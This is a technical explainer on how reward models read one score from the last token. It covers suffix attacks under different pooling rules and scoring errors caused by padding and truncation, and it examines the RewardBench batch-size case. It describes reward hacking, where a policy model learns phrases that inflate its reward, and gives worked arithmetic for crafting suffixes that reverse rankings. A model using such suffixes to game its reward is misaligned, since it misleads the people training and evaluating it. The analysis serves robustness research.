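# Last-token pooling in reward models as an attack surface

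## How a reward model turns a response into one score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons in which people or other models have marked the better of two responses. They then use its scores to train language models, pick the best of several drafts, or rank texts. To build most reward models, developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer, called the head, that outputs the score. In the usual design, the head receives only the network's internal state at the last position, a rule called last-token pooling.

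With last-token pooling, everything the network has computed about a response can affect the score only through the final position. A sentence added after the answer, a stray closing marker or a cut in the wrong place might therefore change the score a lot without making the answer any better or worse. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the response doesn't improve. A reward model's attack surface is the range of inputs that make this possible.

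### Tokens, hidden states and causal attention

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. A few tokens don't represent text. The EOS (end-of-sequence) token marks where a text ends, and padding tokens fill out shorter texts so that all the texts in a batch are the same length.

To score a response, a reward model runs the prompt and response as one sequence through a transformer, a stack of layers that each compute a vector at every token position. The last layer's vector at a position is called the hidden state. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, each hidden state has 2,048 numbers. h_t denotes the hidden state at position t, and h_T denotes the one at the final position.

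Positions share information through attention, which lets each position take in a weighted mix of what other positions hold. In models that generate text, attention is causal, meaning that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The sentences "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" therefore have identical hidden states up to and including the word "is", and differ only from the city name onward.

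The last position is thus the only one that can draw on the whole response, and *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for reading the score there. Older text classifiers, such as those built on BERT, instead read a special token placed at the start, which worked because BERT's attention runs in both directions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the last token of a modern reward model as the stand-in for BERT's special token. Under causal attention, a token at the start would hold information only about itself. Both kinds of network are used as reward models, as *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes, but last-token pooling concerns the causal kind.

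### From one vector to a score

The head is usually a weighted sum. For a prompt x and a response y,

r(x, y) = w · h_T

where w is a vector of learned weights, as long as the hidden state. Some versions add a constant. *CRISP* (2026), a recent project on judging cultural propriety, uses this formula on two Qwen3 models and takes h_T from the last token that is not padding. Others put a small network in place of the weighted sum. In *OR Else* (2026) the language model stays frozen and only a head of about a million parameters learns anything. The input to the head is still the one vector. Serving software follows the same convention: according to vLLM's *Reward Usages*, the documentation of a widely used package, a language model that the package converts into a scorer reads the last token by default.

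The weights come from preference data. Each example holds a prompt, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, and the training rests on a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in a few steps. Suppose every item has a hidden strength p > 0, and the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as p = e^r, so that the score r can be any number, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_i). The chance becomes

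P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the judge really made:

L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Training lowers the pairwise loss, which equals log 2, about 0.693, when the two responses have the same score and approaches zero as the chosen response's score rises above the other. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. A score of 2.0 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another score.

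Suppose the better of two responses scores 2.0 and the weaker one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the model gives the better response an 82% chance of being preferred. If somebody adds a phrase to the end of the weaker response and raises its score by 2 points, to 2.5, the difference becomes −0.5 and the chance falls to 38%. Any increase of more than 1.5 points would have reversed the order. A 2-point increase is large but not extreme. In the summarisation models trained for *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), scores on the validation data had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 to 1.9 points, depending on model size.

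The loss depends only on the score at the final token. The same head can produce a score at any token, but nothing in standard training makes the earlier scores meaningful. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained standard reward models from seven base models and read the score halfway through each response. At that point the models picked the preferred response 48 to 60% of the time, close to chance, compared with 84 to 94% at the end. Half a response contains less evidence than a whole one, which explains only part of the gap. On the largest base model, a variant trained to give sensible scores at every position reached 89% at the halfway point, compared with 60% for the standard version.

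Huang and colleagues print one response token by token. It is a summary of a Reddit post that ends in the words "leave me alone?", followed by the EOS token. The head gives −4.63 at "leave", −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token. Only the 0.65 counts. From "alone" to the end the number climbs by about 2.5 points, more than the 2 points in the example above, over a question mark and an invisible marker. This is a difference between reading positions and no proof that added text would move the final score by as much. It does show that reading the wrong position can be costly, and Huang and colleagues go so far as to call the reward of a text without an EOS token undefined. (Which token the software in fact reads, after padding and truncation, depends on details of the code.)

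### Other ways to pool

Pooling is the general name for the rule that turns the hidden states of all tokens into the one vector or number that becomes the score. The main options are these:

- Last-token pooling keeps h_T, the hidden state at the final non-padding token.
- EOS-token pooling keeps the hidden state at the EOS token, which comes to the same thing whenever the text ends in one.
- Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all tokens, (1/T) Σ h_t.
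- Max pooling computes w · h_t at every token and keeps the largest result.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average Σ β_t h_t, with learned weights β_t that add up to 1.

The dominant design is a linear head on the last token, according to *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), but variants exist. Huang and colleagues report that the researcher Andrej Karpathy said newer OpenAI systems read the reward at a special token reserved for that purpose.

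### Scorers of other kinds

A classifier reward model has a scoring head that gives one number for a whole response. It is the main subject here, but several related types of model also score responses.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, such as each line of a mathematical argument, and then combines the step scores. It may average them or take the lowest, in which case one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, note that an ordinary scoring head can score steps if it reads the hidden state at the end of each one. The overall score then depends on several positions, though each step's score is still read at the end of that step.

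A generative judge keeps the layer that predicts words and gives its assessment as text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, divides such judges into two groups. Probability-based judges turn the probability of a particular word into a score. For example, a developer might ask whether the response is good and take the probability of "Yes" as the reward, which again means reading one position. Critique-based judges write out reasons before the verdict. This takes longer than the single pass through the network that a classifier reward model needs, and Lambert adds that generative judges still tend to trail classifier reward models on reward-modelling tests. Both differences help explain why the one-number design has lasted.

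An implicit reward model uses no pooling. It computes its score by summing a term for every token in the response, based on the probability that a language model assigns to the token relative to a reference model. Razin and colleagues found that these models rely more on surface wording than models with a scoring head do, so removing the single reading position does not guarantee a more robust score.

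### Who could move the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model in training) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most set-ups limit how far the policy drifts from the starting model by subtracting a penalty for drift. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the top score. Reward models also rank or label texts that people or other programs have written. For this reason, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) group reward models with the models that rank search results in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*.

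Tamber and colleagues describe the policy as an adversary of the reward model, though it can exploit the reward model's errors without planning to. If responses with a certain closing phrase happen to score 2 points higher, each update makes the phrase a little more common, and after enough updates it may appear in every response. Huang and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning for a million sampled responses, which gave the policy many chances to find such errors by luck. Best-of-N sampling exploits errors without any learning, because picking the highest-scoring response favours those that the reward model has overrated.

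The other manipulator is a person who submits text. In search, people write passages that rank highly for unrelated queries in order to spread advertising or misinformation. Anyone whose writing is scored by a reward model has a similar opportunity. The two cases call for different evidence. A policy can only find endings that it has some chance of writing, but it receives a score for every attempt. A person can submit any string, including gibberish, but may see few scores or none. A strange suffix that takes thousands of search steps to find is therefore a threat from a determined person with access to the model, while an ordinary polite closing that raises the score by half a point is more of a problem in training.

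Tamber and colleagues define success differently for two attacks. When they edit a rejected response, the attack succeeds if the result outscores the chosen one, as in the worked example. When they insert an unrelated sentence into a good response, the attack succeeds if the score rises at all, so its success rate can be high even when the shifts are too small to change a single ranking.

### Three claims to keep apart

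Discussions of last-token pooling easily run three claims together.

The reward head computes the score as w · h_T, where w is the head's weight vector and h_T is the hidden state at the last token. Using only one position does not in itself imply a weakness, because h_T can depend on every earlier token, and a network could in principle learn to give a trailing phrase no weight.

Another claim is that the score is unusually sensitive to text near the last token. Testing this requires comparing the effect of the same text at different positions. A masking test in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) seems to support the claim. Zang masked each prompt and response from the front in ten equal stages. Accuracy held steady at first and dropped sharply only after 80% of the text was masked, and Zang concludes that reward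 models focus too much on late tokens. The result supports this less than it seems to, because the sequence begins with the prompt, which both responses share, so masking it removes nothing that tells them apart. Zang also blames causal attention for cutting the model off from preceding tokens, but causal attention hides the following tokens. Finally, the test measures how much accuracy drops when text is removed, rather than how far the score moves when text is added.

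The remaining claim is that another pooling rule would be less sensitive. Miao and colleagues give a reason to expect this, arguing that last-token pooling is good at catching signals at the end, such as a wrong conclusion, while mean pooling dilutes local signals in a long text. But their argument concerns where the evidence of quality lies in ordinary responses, and a rule's accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to how well it resists adversarial edits. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared pooling rules for simple classifiers on hidden states and found max pooling less accurate than last-token pooling in every case. That result is little evidence of which rule's output a hostile suffix would change more. Settling the question would require comparing reward models that share a base model and training data and differ only in their pooling rule, under the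 same edits. Without that comparison, a weakness at the end of the text could have another cause. For example, if a reward model overrates a closing phrase because its training pairs never penalised one, averaging over all positions may shrink the error or may only spread it out.

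## What the arithmetic of pooling implies for added text

If a response has T tokens and somebody appends k more, causal attention leaves the hidden states h_1 to h_T exactly as they were, and k new ones follow them. The effect of the suffix on the score then depends on how the pooling rule treats the new positions. (None of this applies to BERT-style reward models, in which a suffix can change every hidden state.)

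Simple arithmetic with hypothetical numbers shows how large the effect of added text could be under each pooling rule. Measuring the effect in trained reward models requires experiments.

### One suffix, two pooling rules

Let s_t = w · h_t be the number that a linear head gives when it reads position t, and call it the token score. Because the head is linear, the score of the averaged hidden state equals the average of the token scores:

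w · (1/T) Σ h_t = (1/T) Σ s_t

If a 400-token response has an average token score of 1.0 and a 10-token suffix scoring 6 per token is added, mean pooling gives (400 × 1.0 + 10 × 6) / 410 = 460/410 ≈ 1.12, an increase of 0.12. Last-token pooling gives 6, the score of the suffix's final token, which is an increase of 5 points if the response's own last token scored 1.0. In the earlier example of two competing responses, any increase of more than 1.5 points reversed the ranking, so this suffix would reverse it under last-token pooling but not under mean pooling.

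In general, mean pooling moves the score by

(k / (T + k)) × (average suffix token score − average response token score)

The protection depends entirely on the fraction k/(T + k), so it is weak when the response is short or the suffix is long. After a 20-token answer, the same suffix raises the score to 80/30 = 2.67, an increase of 1.67 points. At 6 points per token, a 172-token suffix raises the score of the 400-token response by just over 1.5 points.

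The comparison also assumes that token scores are about the same size in both models, which favors mean pooling. Nikulkov measured the mean squared change in output from one token to the next in standard last-token reward models. It was 9.18 for a model built on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.99 for one built on Qwen3 32B, or roughly 3 points and 1 point per token. With outputs this erratic, switching a finished last-token model to averaging would not reliably give sensible scores. The "average of 1.0" applies to a model trained with mean pooling from the start.

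In a mean-pooled reward model, every difference in quality has to change the average token score. Suppose a wrong claim takes up 10 tokens of a 400-token response and doesn't affect any other token's score. To lower the average by 1.5 points, each of the 10 tokens must score 60 points lower. A model with negative token scores of that size may well have positive ones too, and a 10-token suffix scoring about 62 points above the average per token would raise the average by 1.5. The 10 scores don't have to fall as far if the tokens after the error also score lower, which causal attention allows. Still, a suffix that scores only 6 per token may be a weak attack on a mean-pooled model.

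### Heads that are not linear

The averaging step fails when the head is a small neural network, as in the AdaJudge models of Miao and colleagues, because the score of an averaged vector no longer equals the average of the individual vectors' scores.

Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state equals 1 at all 400 response tokens and 6 at the 10 suffix tokens. Adding the suffix raises the coordinate's mean from 1 to 1.12. If the head computes 20 × max(0, u − 1.05), where u is the pooled coordinate, the score rises from 0 to 1.44, about twelve times the change in the coordinate. Scoring each token first and then averaging would give 2.41. If the head's threshold were 2 instead of 1.05, the suffix would not change the pooled score.

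With mean pooling, adding a k-token suffix to a T-token response still moves the pooled vector only k/(T + k) of the distance from the response's average hidden state to the suffix's. If the head's output can change by at most L per unit of movement, the score can change by at most L × k/(T + k) × that distance. If the head is steep, L is large and this limit may be too high to be useful.

### Attention pooling and max pooling

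Attention pooling first gives each token a number called a logit, a_t, which in AdaJudge is a learned linear function of h_t. The softmax function then turns the logits into the weights:

β_t = e^(a_t) / Σ e^(a_j)

Because the weights are exponential in the logits, a single token can outweigh hundreds. If the 400 response tokens have logit 0 and one added token has logit 8, the added token's weight is e^8 / (e^8 + 400) = 2,981/3,381, or about 88%. With token scores of 1.0 and 6 as before, the pooled score is 5.41, close to the 6 that last-token pooling gives. The added token reaches half of the total weight at a logit of ln 400, or about 6. Under mean pooling, its weight would be 1/401, or about 0.25%.

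A logit gap of 8 is high but plausible. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports the gap between the highest and lowest logits in the attention heads of Google's Gemma 2B as it read a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average gap was 5.69 and the widest was 14.78. These are heads inside a language model, not pooling layers, but the range gives some sense of scale. At a gap of 5.69, the added token would have 43% of the weight.

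*Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (Brothers, 2025) makes a theoretical case for attention pooling. It divides the input vectors into relevant and irrelevant ones and defines the ideal pool as the average of the relevant ones alone. Mean pooling reaches that ideal only if there are no irrelevant vectors or if their average equals that of the relevant ones. Attention pooling comes close to it, for any mix of the two, when every relevant vector has a logit well above every irrelevant one. For instance, if 20 relevant tokens have logits 5 above those of the other 390, which include a 10-token suffix, the whole suffix gets 0.3% of the weight, compared with 2.4% under mean pooling. But the guarantee depends on that gap, and the 88% example doesn't meet the condition because an irrelevant token has the highest logit. The irrelevant vectors in Brothers's experiments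 were distractors that weren't designed to attract weight, whereas an attacker selects a hostile suffix for its effect on the score.

One of the two versions of max pooling keeps the largest token score. In that version, a single suffix token with a score of 6 sets the result to 6 unless some response token already scores higher. Text added at the end can never lower the score, so a failed attack leaves it unchanged. One high-scoring token is enough whether the response is 400 tokens long or 40,000.

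The other version, which Brothers analyses, takes the maximum of each coordinate of the hidden state across tokens and passes the resulting vector to the head. Suppose a two-coordinate model has w = (1, −1) and the largest values among the response tokens are 2 and 3, for a score of −1. A suffix token with the values (7, 0) raises the first maximum to 7 and leaves the second at 3, so the score becomes 4. One extreme token is again enough to raise the score, but in this version a suffix can also lower it by raising a coordinate with a negative weight. The pooled vector (7, 3) combines values from different tokens and may not resemble the hidden state of any real text.

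### Reading a response token or a closing token

So far, the last token has been the end of the suffix. But many reward models receive text in a chat template, a set of fixed markers around the prompt and the response. If the template places a marker after the response and the model computes its score at that marker, the last token is the same for every input. Both designs are called last-token pooling, but they expose the score to added text in different ways.

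In the AdaJudge models, the last-token branch reads the final token of the answer, so adding a suffix changes which token it reads. A transformer begins with a fixed vector for each vocabulary item, its embedding, and every layer adds its output to the running vector at that position. The final hidden state therefore starts from the last token's embedding. The last token also determines the query, the vector that sets how strongly its position draws on each earlier one. Whoever writes the suffix chooses the starting vector and the query, and also supplies new text to attend to. Changing only the final punctuation mark changes both the starting vector and the query, even though the earlier text stays the same.

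With a fixed closing token, the starting vector never changes, and a suffix can act only through attention. The effect within one attention head has a simple form. Let o be the head's output at the closing token without the suffix, and let o_s be the output if the closing token attended to the suffix alone. With the suffix in place, the output is

o′ = (1 − λ) o + λ o_s

where λ is the suffix's share of the total attention weight. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) derives this identity for learned vectors that a developer puts in front of a text, and the algebra is the same for tokens behind it. The share depends on the softmax in the same way as in attention pooling. Ten suffix tokens with the same logits as 400 others have 2.4% of the weight, and one token with a logit 8 higher has 88%. When logits are similar, what counts is relative length, and *PrefixMemory-Tuning*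 (2025) notes that the share is large when the added part is long relative to the input and small when the input is long.

In the first layer, a suffix can only mix its own content into what the closing token takes from the response. It doesn't change which parts of the response the closing token draws on, apart from the effect of the token's greater distance from the response. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov et al., 2023) proves a similar result for added context, which cannot change the relative attention over existing content and can only shift a layer's output in a fixed direction. From the second layer on, the response's hidden states are still unchanged, but the closing token's vector and query now contain some suffix content. The closing token's attention to the response can shift as a result, for example away from a sentence with an error in it. The formula for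 a single head therefore leaves out some of the ways a suffix can act in a deep network.

A closing token in effect does attention pooling inside the network, in every head of every layer. Brothers points out that, apart from the last feed-forward step, reading the class token of a BERT-style model differs from attention pooling only in the vector that supplies the query. In Brothers's tests with small bidirectional networks, the class token handled distractors slightly worse than plain averaging did. A fixed reading position stops an attacker from swapping the last token, but the text before that token can still compete for attention.

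### Where the simple argument breaks down

The worked numbers make last-token pooling look fragile and mean pooling look safe. Neither impression follows from the arithmetic.

A reward model can learn to ignore a suffix when it computes the final position. Suppose the closing token's attention logits are 8 lower for each of 10 suffix tokens than for each of the 400 response tokens. The suffix then gets less than 0.001% of the attention, and it would take about 1.2 million such tokens to get half. Even when the last token is part of the suffix, the network can copy its assessment forward from the end of the real answer, and the reward head can give zero weight to the directions in which one final word differs from another. The score would then be the same with and without the suffix. Whether training produces such a network depends on the preference data. A reward model should not ignore all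 trailing text, because a last sentence that retracts a correct answer ought to lower the score.

Very long filler is harder to ignore. Veličković and colleagues prove that if all logits lie within a range δ, no token among n can have more than e^δ / n of the attention, so the weight on any given sentence of the response must shrink towards zero as n grows. This bound is too loose to matter much at ordinary lengths. For the average Gemma 2B head, with δ = 5.69, the cap on a token's weight drops below 1% only beyond about 30,000 tokens, and for the head with the widest range, only beyond some 260 million. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) makes the same point by showing that the logit gap a head needs grows with the logarithm of the length. To keep 90% of the attention on 10 important tokens, a head needs a gap of 5.9 over 400 other tokens, 8.2 over 4,000 and 10.5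 over 40,000. Some alternatives to softmax avoid the problem by giving unimportant tokens a weight of exactly zero.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove an extreme form of this for text placed before a query. When the added text is much longer than the task, a transformer will, with high probability, give the same answer to every query that has the same length and the same last token. When the added text is much shorter than the task, its effect is limited. The last token is always the same in a reward model that takes its score from a fixed closing token, so long filler may have a similar effect there, although the theorem doesn't cover text added at the end. Shorter additions can do only mild damage. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of a prompt lowered the F1 score of a last-token harm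 detector from 86.3 to 81.5.

Filler affects mean pooling more directly, since it pulls the average towards its own token score. The average for a poor response rises from −2 to −1 if somebody appends an equal length of text that scores 0. Even low-scoring filler raises the average if it scores higher than the response.

Mean pooling is also vulnerable to text added elsewhere in the response, and the end is the least effective place to attack it. A suffix changes no earlier hidden state, but a sentence at the start can change every hidden state after it. Suppose 10 opening tokens score 6 each and also raise the scores of the 400 tokens that follow from 1.0 to 2.5. The pooled score is then (60 + 1,000) / 410 = 2.59, compared with 1.12 if the same 10 tokens come at the end. An opening line that makes everything after it sound more authoritative could work like this, and a longer response would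 not dilute the effect. A test that adds text only at the end will therefore tend to favour mean pooling.

One might also hope that normalisation keeps scores within safe limits. In many current language models, the last step before the head rescales each hidden state to a length of about √d, where d is the number of coordinates. No suffix can then push the score beyond ‖w‖ × √d, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. For the 2,048 coordinates of Llama-3.2-1B, √d is about 45, so a weight vector of length 1 allows any score from −45 to 45. If hidden states pointed in random directions, typical scores would be about 1 in size, which leaves a suffix room to move the score by dozens of times the usual variation. Mean pooling cuts the maximum shift from about 90 points to 10/410 of that, or 2.2. Even this guarantee, 41 times tighter, is too loose to rule out a reversal at 1.5 points. (Training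 that penalises large hidden states or weights tightens the limit, but it has to tighten it a great deal to matter.)

### The theorem in "Pool Me Wisely"

The most general mathematical comparison of pooling rules is by Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*. Their theorem concerns small changes to an input of fixed length. They call two inputs neighbours if the distance between them is at most ε, and they ask how likely it is that the pooled vectors of two neighbours differ by more than σ. The theorem gives an upper limit γ on that probability:

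γ = c × (ε/σ) × (d/(d − 1))² × C₁C₂

C₁ and C₂ depend on the sizes of the network's weight matrices, and C₁ also grows with the number of tokens n. Only the factor c depends on the pooling rule:

| Pooling rule | Factor c | Value for n = 400, d = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/√n | 0.05 |
| Last token | 1 | 1 |
| Max, by coordinate | √min(n, d) | 20 |
| Sum | √n | 20 |

The proof limits how much one transformer layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, then multiplies that limit by the largest factor the pooling step can contribute. Averaging gives each of n positions a weight of 1/n, and that weight vector has length 1/√n. Picking one token puts a weight of 1 on a single position, so its vector has length 1. A standard inequality turns the limit on distance into a limit on probability. Ennadir and colleagues call this property expressivity. The name can mislead, because in their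 definition a smaller γ means that similar inputs stay close together. They see a trade-off between mean pooling, which smooths out small variations, and rules with a larger factor, which preserve fine distinctions that some tasks need.

The twentyfold advantage of mean pooling over last-token pooling in the table doesn't carry over to suffixes. A suffix changes n, so the longer text isn't a neighbour of the original. The proof also uses a single layer in which every token attends to every other, so it doesn't account for a suffix leaving earlier hidden states unchanged. The 1/√n figure is a worst case for changes spread evenly over all positions. Before attention spreads it, a change confined to one position moves the average by 1/n of its size, and it affects a last-token reading only if that position is the last, in which case it has its full effect.

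The limits are also loose. With one attention head of 64 dimensions, 400 tokens, and all weight sizes and the input bound set to 1, γ is about 417 × ε/σ for last-token pooling and 21 × ε/σ for mean pooling. Since γ is an upper limit on a probability, it is uninformative once it exceeds 1. Even under mean pooling, this happens when the input changes by a twentieth of σ. A smaller γ also doesn't prove that the actual movement is smaller.

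Ennadir and colleagues found roughly the predicted pattern when they added random noise to inputs: mean pooling stayed stable and sum pooling reacted strongly. But the theorem's ranking of the rules was a poor guide to which classifiers a deliberate attack could fool. The attack they tested is a standard one-step method that nudges every pixel of an image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. On the CIFAR-10 image set, the smaller of two attack strengths succeeded 18.6% of the time against a classifier that reads a single class token and 18.9% against one that uses mean pooling. On CIFAR-100 the rates were 34.3% and 32.4%. Sum pooling, which is tied for the largest factor in the table, had the lowest success rate in every test, between 10.9% and 20.7%.

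## Which token the software reads after padding and truncation

To compute w · h_T, the software must work out which position is T. To score many texts at once, a program arranges them in a table of token IDs, with one row per text and padding in the shorter rows, so the last column holds the end of the text in some rows and padding in others. A length limit may also remove the end of a text before the network processes it. In either case, even a well-trained reward model can return a score from the wrong position.

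### Three rules for finding the last token

Many open reward models run on transformers, a library from Hugging Face. Developers have used three rules to find the last token, and each compares every token's number with the padding token's.

- The first-padding rule finds the first padding token and goes back one position. Huang and colleagues used it for their summarisation models.
- The count rule counts the tokens that are not padding and subtracts one, because programs number positions from zero. It appears in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, an old version of the library's classifier for the language model GPT-2.
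- The rightmost rule takes the rightmost token that is not padding. It is the rule in the library's current shared code, Hugging Face's *modeling layers* (2025).

In the row [5, 17, 42, 2, 0, 0], 2 is the EOS token and 0 is padding. The first padding token is at position 4, so the first-padding rule selects position 3. The row has four non-padding tokens, so the count rule also selects position 3. The rightmost rule selects the same position, so all three rules select the EOS token.

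The rules disagree when the padding is on the left. Programs that generate text pad prompts on the left so that each prompt runs straight into its response, and the same layout can carry over into scoring. The row becomes [0, 0, 5, 17, 42, 2]. The rightmost rule still reads the EOS token. The first-padding rule finds padding at position 0 and goes back to position −1, which in Python means the last position, so it happens to read the right token. The count rule still computes position 3, which now holds 17.

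With p padding tokens on the left, the count rule reads p positions too early. If a row contains at least as much padding as text, the rule reads a padding position, where the hidden state holds nothing about the response because attention is causal. The forum post *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions* describes a left-padded GPT-2 model whose outputs changed only at the padding positions after a library upgrade. The user's classifier scores changed too, so the classifier must have used at least one padding position.

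Hugging Face's description of its old GPT-2 classifier already said that the classifier used the last non-padding token of each row, but the count rule finds that token only under right padding. The contributor Rocketknight1 (2025) corrected this in pull request 35911, *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*. The work began with Google's Gemma models and grew to cover the library's other classifiers, and a reviewer approved it on 30 January 2025. It missed BioGPT, a model for biomedical text. Sun (2026) corrected that model in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*, and calls it the last classifier of its kind still using the count rule. Under left padding, it had returned wrong scores and a wrong training loss with no error message, and anyone who trained it that way was also fitting the head to the wrong positions.

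According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page, the current library still reads the last column of every row if the developer has defined no padding token, or if the software receives embeddings instead of token numbers and so has no numbers to compare. The second case could mislead researchers who search for hostile suffixes by adjusting embeddings, if they score several right-padded texts at once.

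### When EOS and padding are the same token

GPT-2 has no padding token by default, and the current code stops with an error if a user tries to score several texts at once without one. The usual solution is to reuse the EOS token as padding, which the help thread *Throwing Error for AutoModelForSequence Classification* does in two lines of code. Qwen3 ships with a similar overlap, in which padding shares the ID 151643 with another special token. ManasVardhan and raushan, two contributors to a 2026 fix, report that such overlaps caused false alarms in a padding check in the library's text-generation code.

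All three rules treat every token with the padding number as padding. If EOS has the same number, the EOS token that ends a text is treated as padding too. Suppose 2 is the number for both, and the row is [5, 2, 17, 42, 2, 2]. It holds a short earlier turn (5), an EOS token, the answer (17, 42), the closing EOS token and one padding token. The first-padding rule stops at the first EOS token and reads 5. The count rule counts three tokens that are not 2 and reads position 2, which holds 17. The rightmost rule reads 42. None of the rules reads the closing EOS token, which is at position 4.

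The table gives the token that each rule reads for this text under four layouts.

| Layout | First-padding rule | Count rule | Rightmost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate padding, right: [5, 2, 17, 42, 2, 0] | closing EOS | closing EOS | closing EOS |
| Separate padding, left: [0, 5, 2, 17, 42, 2] | closing EOS | 42 | closing EOS |
| Shared token, right: [5, 2, 17, 42, 2, 2] | 5 | 17 | 42 |
| Shared token, left: [2, 5, 2, 17, 42, 2] | closing EOS | EOS after the earlier turn | 42 |

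Reading 42 works as intended if the developer trained the reward model with the same rule, because the head learned to score the last word of the answer. But a developer may have added the closing EOS token to give the model a fixed reading position. In that case, the shared number removes that position, and whoever writes a suffix can choose the last token.

The first-padding rule has a worse problem when padding and EOS share a token and the batch is padded on the left, because the position it reads then depends on the other texts in the batch. Scored alone, the row [5, 17, 42, 2] needs no padding. The first 2 is at the end, so the rule reads 42. If the batch also contains a text one token longer, the row becomes [2, 5, 17, 42, 2]. The first 2 is now at position 0, and the rule reads the closing EOS token. The same response can therefore get two different scores. The rightmost rule reads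 42 in both cases.

A program can avoid the ambiguity by recording where the text ends instead of inferring it from token numbers. Most software already builds an attention mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which positions the network should ignore. For [5, 2, 17, 42, 2, 2] the mask is [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0], and its last 1 marks the closing EOS token. The library's current code passes the mask to the network but doesn't use it to choose the reading position. The training library NeMo RL pads on the right throughout, partly because a single length value then marks the end of the text, according to NVIDIA's *Padding in NeMo RL*. A separate padding token also avoids the ambiguity. RLHFlow's configuration file for its reward model ArmoRM uses token 128256 for padding and 128001 for EOS.

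Huang and colleagues advise against using the same token for EOS and padding for another reason. Training code usually skips padding when it computes the loss. If EOS and padding share a token ID, the code skips EOS too, and the policy never learns to stop. More of its responses then hit the length limit and reach the reward model without an EOS token.

### The RewardBench case

RewardBench is a benchmark and toolkit that measures how often a reward model agrees with human or AI preference labels. A user found that one model's accuracy depended on the batch size, the number of texts scored at once. On the same data, accuracy was 0.429 at batch size 1, 0.476 at batch size 2 and 0.480 at batch size 3. The newsletter Interconnects published the investigation as *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*.

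Truncation left two inputs to a different reward model, built on Mistral 7B, without an EOS token. In a batch of five texts, three rows ended in token 2, which that model uses for both EOS and padding. The two longest rows ended in ordinary word tokens because the length limit had cut them from the right without putting an EOS token back, even though the user had switched on the setting that adds one. The toolkit's maintainers responded by turning truncation off and moving the padding to the left.

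Moving the padding to the left is safe under the rightmost rule, but under the count rule it would have introduced the error that pull request 35911 later corrected. The same change could therefore have fixed one classifier and broken another.

The missing EOS token probably does not explain the jump from 0.429 to 0.476, because a similar jump appeared in reruns without the two changes. In those reruns, Interconnects measured accuracies of 0.431 at batch size 1 and 0.477 at batch size 5, a difference of 45 pairs out of 985. Yet the average score of the chosen responses differed by less than 0.0001 points between the two runs, and that of the rejected responses by about 0.0003. Scores at neighbouring tokens in Nikulkov's reward models differed by roughly 1 to 3 points, so the averages would probably have moved much further if the batch size had changed which token the software read in many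 rows.

Ties would explain the numbers better. If a prompt is longer than the limit, truncation removes both responses and leaves two identical inputs. Scored one at a time, they get identical scores, and the pair counts as a miss if the program requires the chosen response to score higher. In larger batches, tiny rounding differences break the ties, and about half of these pairs count as correct. About 90 such pairs would produce the whole jump in accuracy. With truncation off, accuracy at batch size 1 rose to 0.466, as we would expect if ties were the cause. This explanation is only a guess, because Interconnects doesn't report how many pairs tied.

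After the two changes, accuracy for the same model still ranged from 0.465 to 0.479 across five batch sizes. Interconnects describes an error of 1 to 3% as unavoidable in most accuracy figures and suggests that accuracy should vary less for models with a wider gap between chosen and rejected scores. The published reruns give little support for that. Accuracy varied by 1.1 percentage points for a strong model with an average gap of 2.6 points, and by 1.0 percentage points for an older model with a gap of 0.8.

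The chat template had a much larger effect on the scores themselves. Correcting the template for the model in the complaint raised the average chosen score from 2.68 to 3.61 and the average rejected score from 2.77 to 3.77. Because both rose by about a point, accuracy hardly changed. The shift would matter more to a system that compares scores with a fixed threshold or penalty.

### Telling noise from a wrong position

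Computers round numbers, and the order in which a graphics processor adds them can vary with the shape of the batch. The resulting differences are usually small. When Huang and colleagues compared left and right padding in their largest reward model, the average score changed by about 0.0005 points. (Individual scores may have moved further in both directions and cancelled out.)

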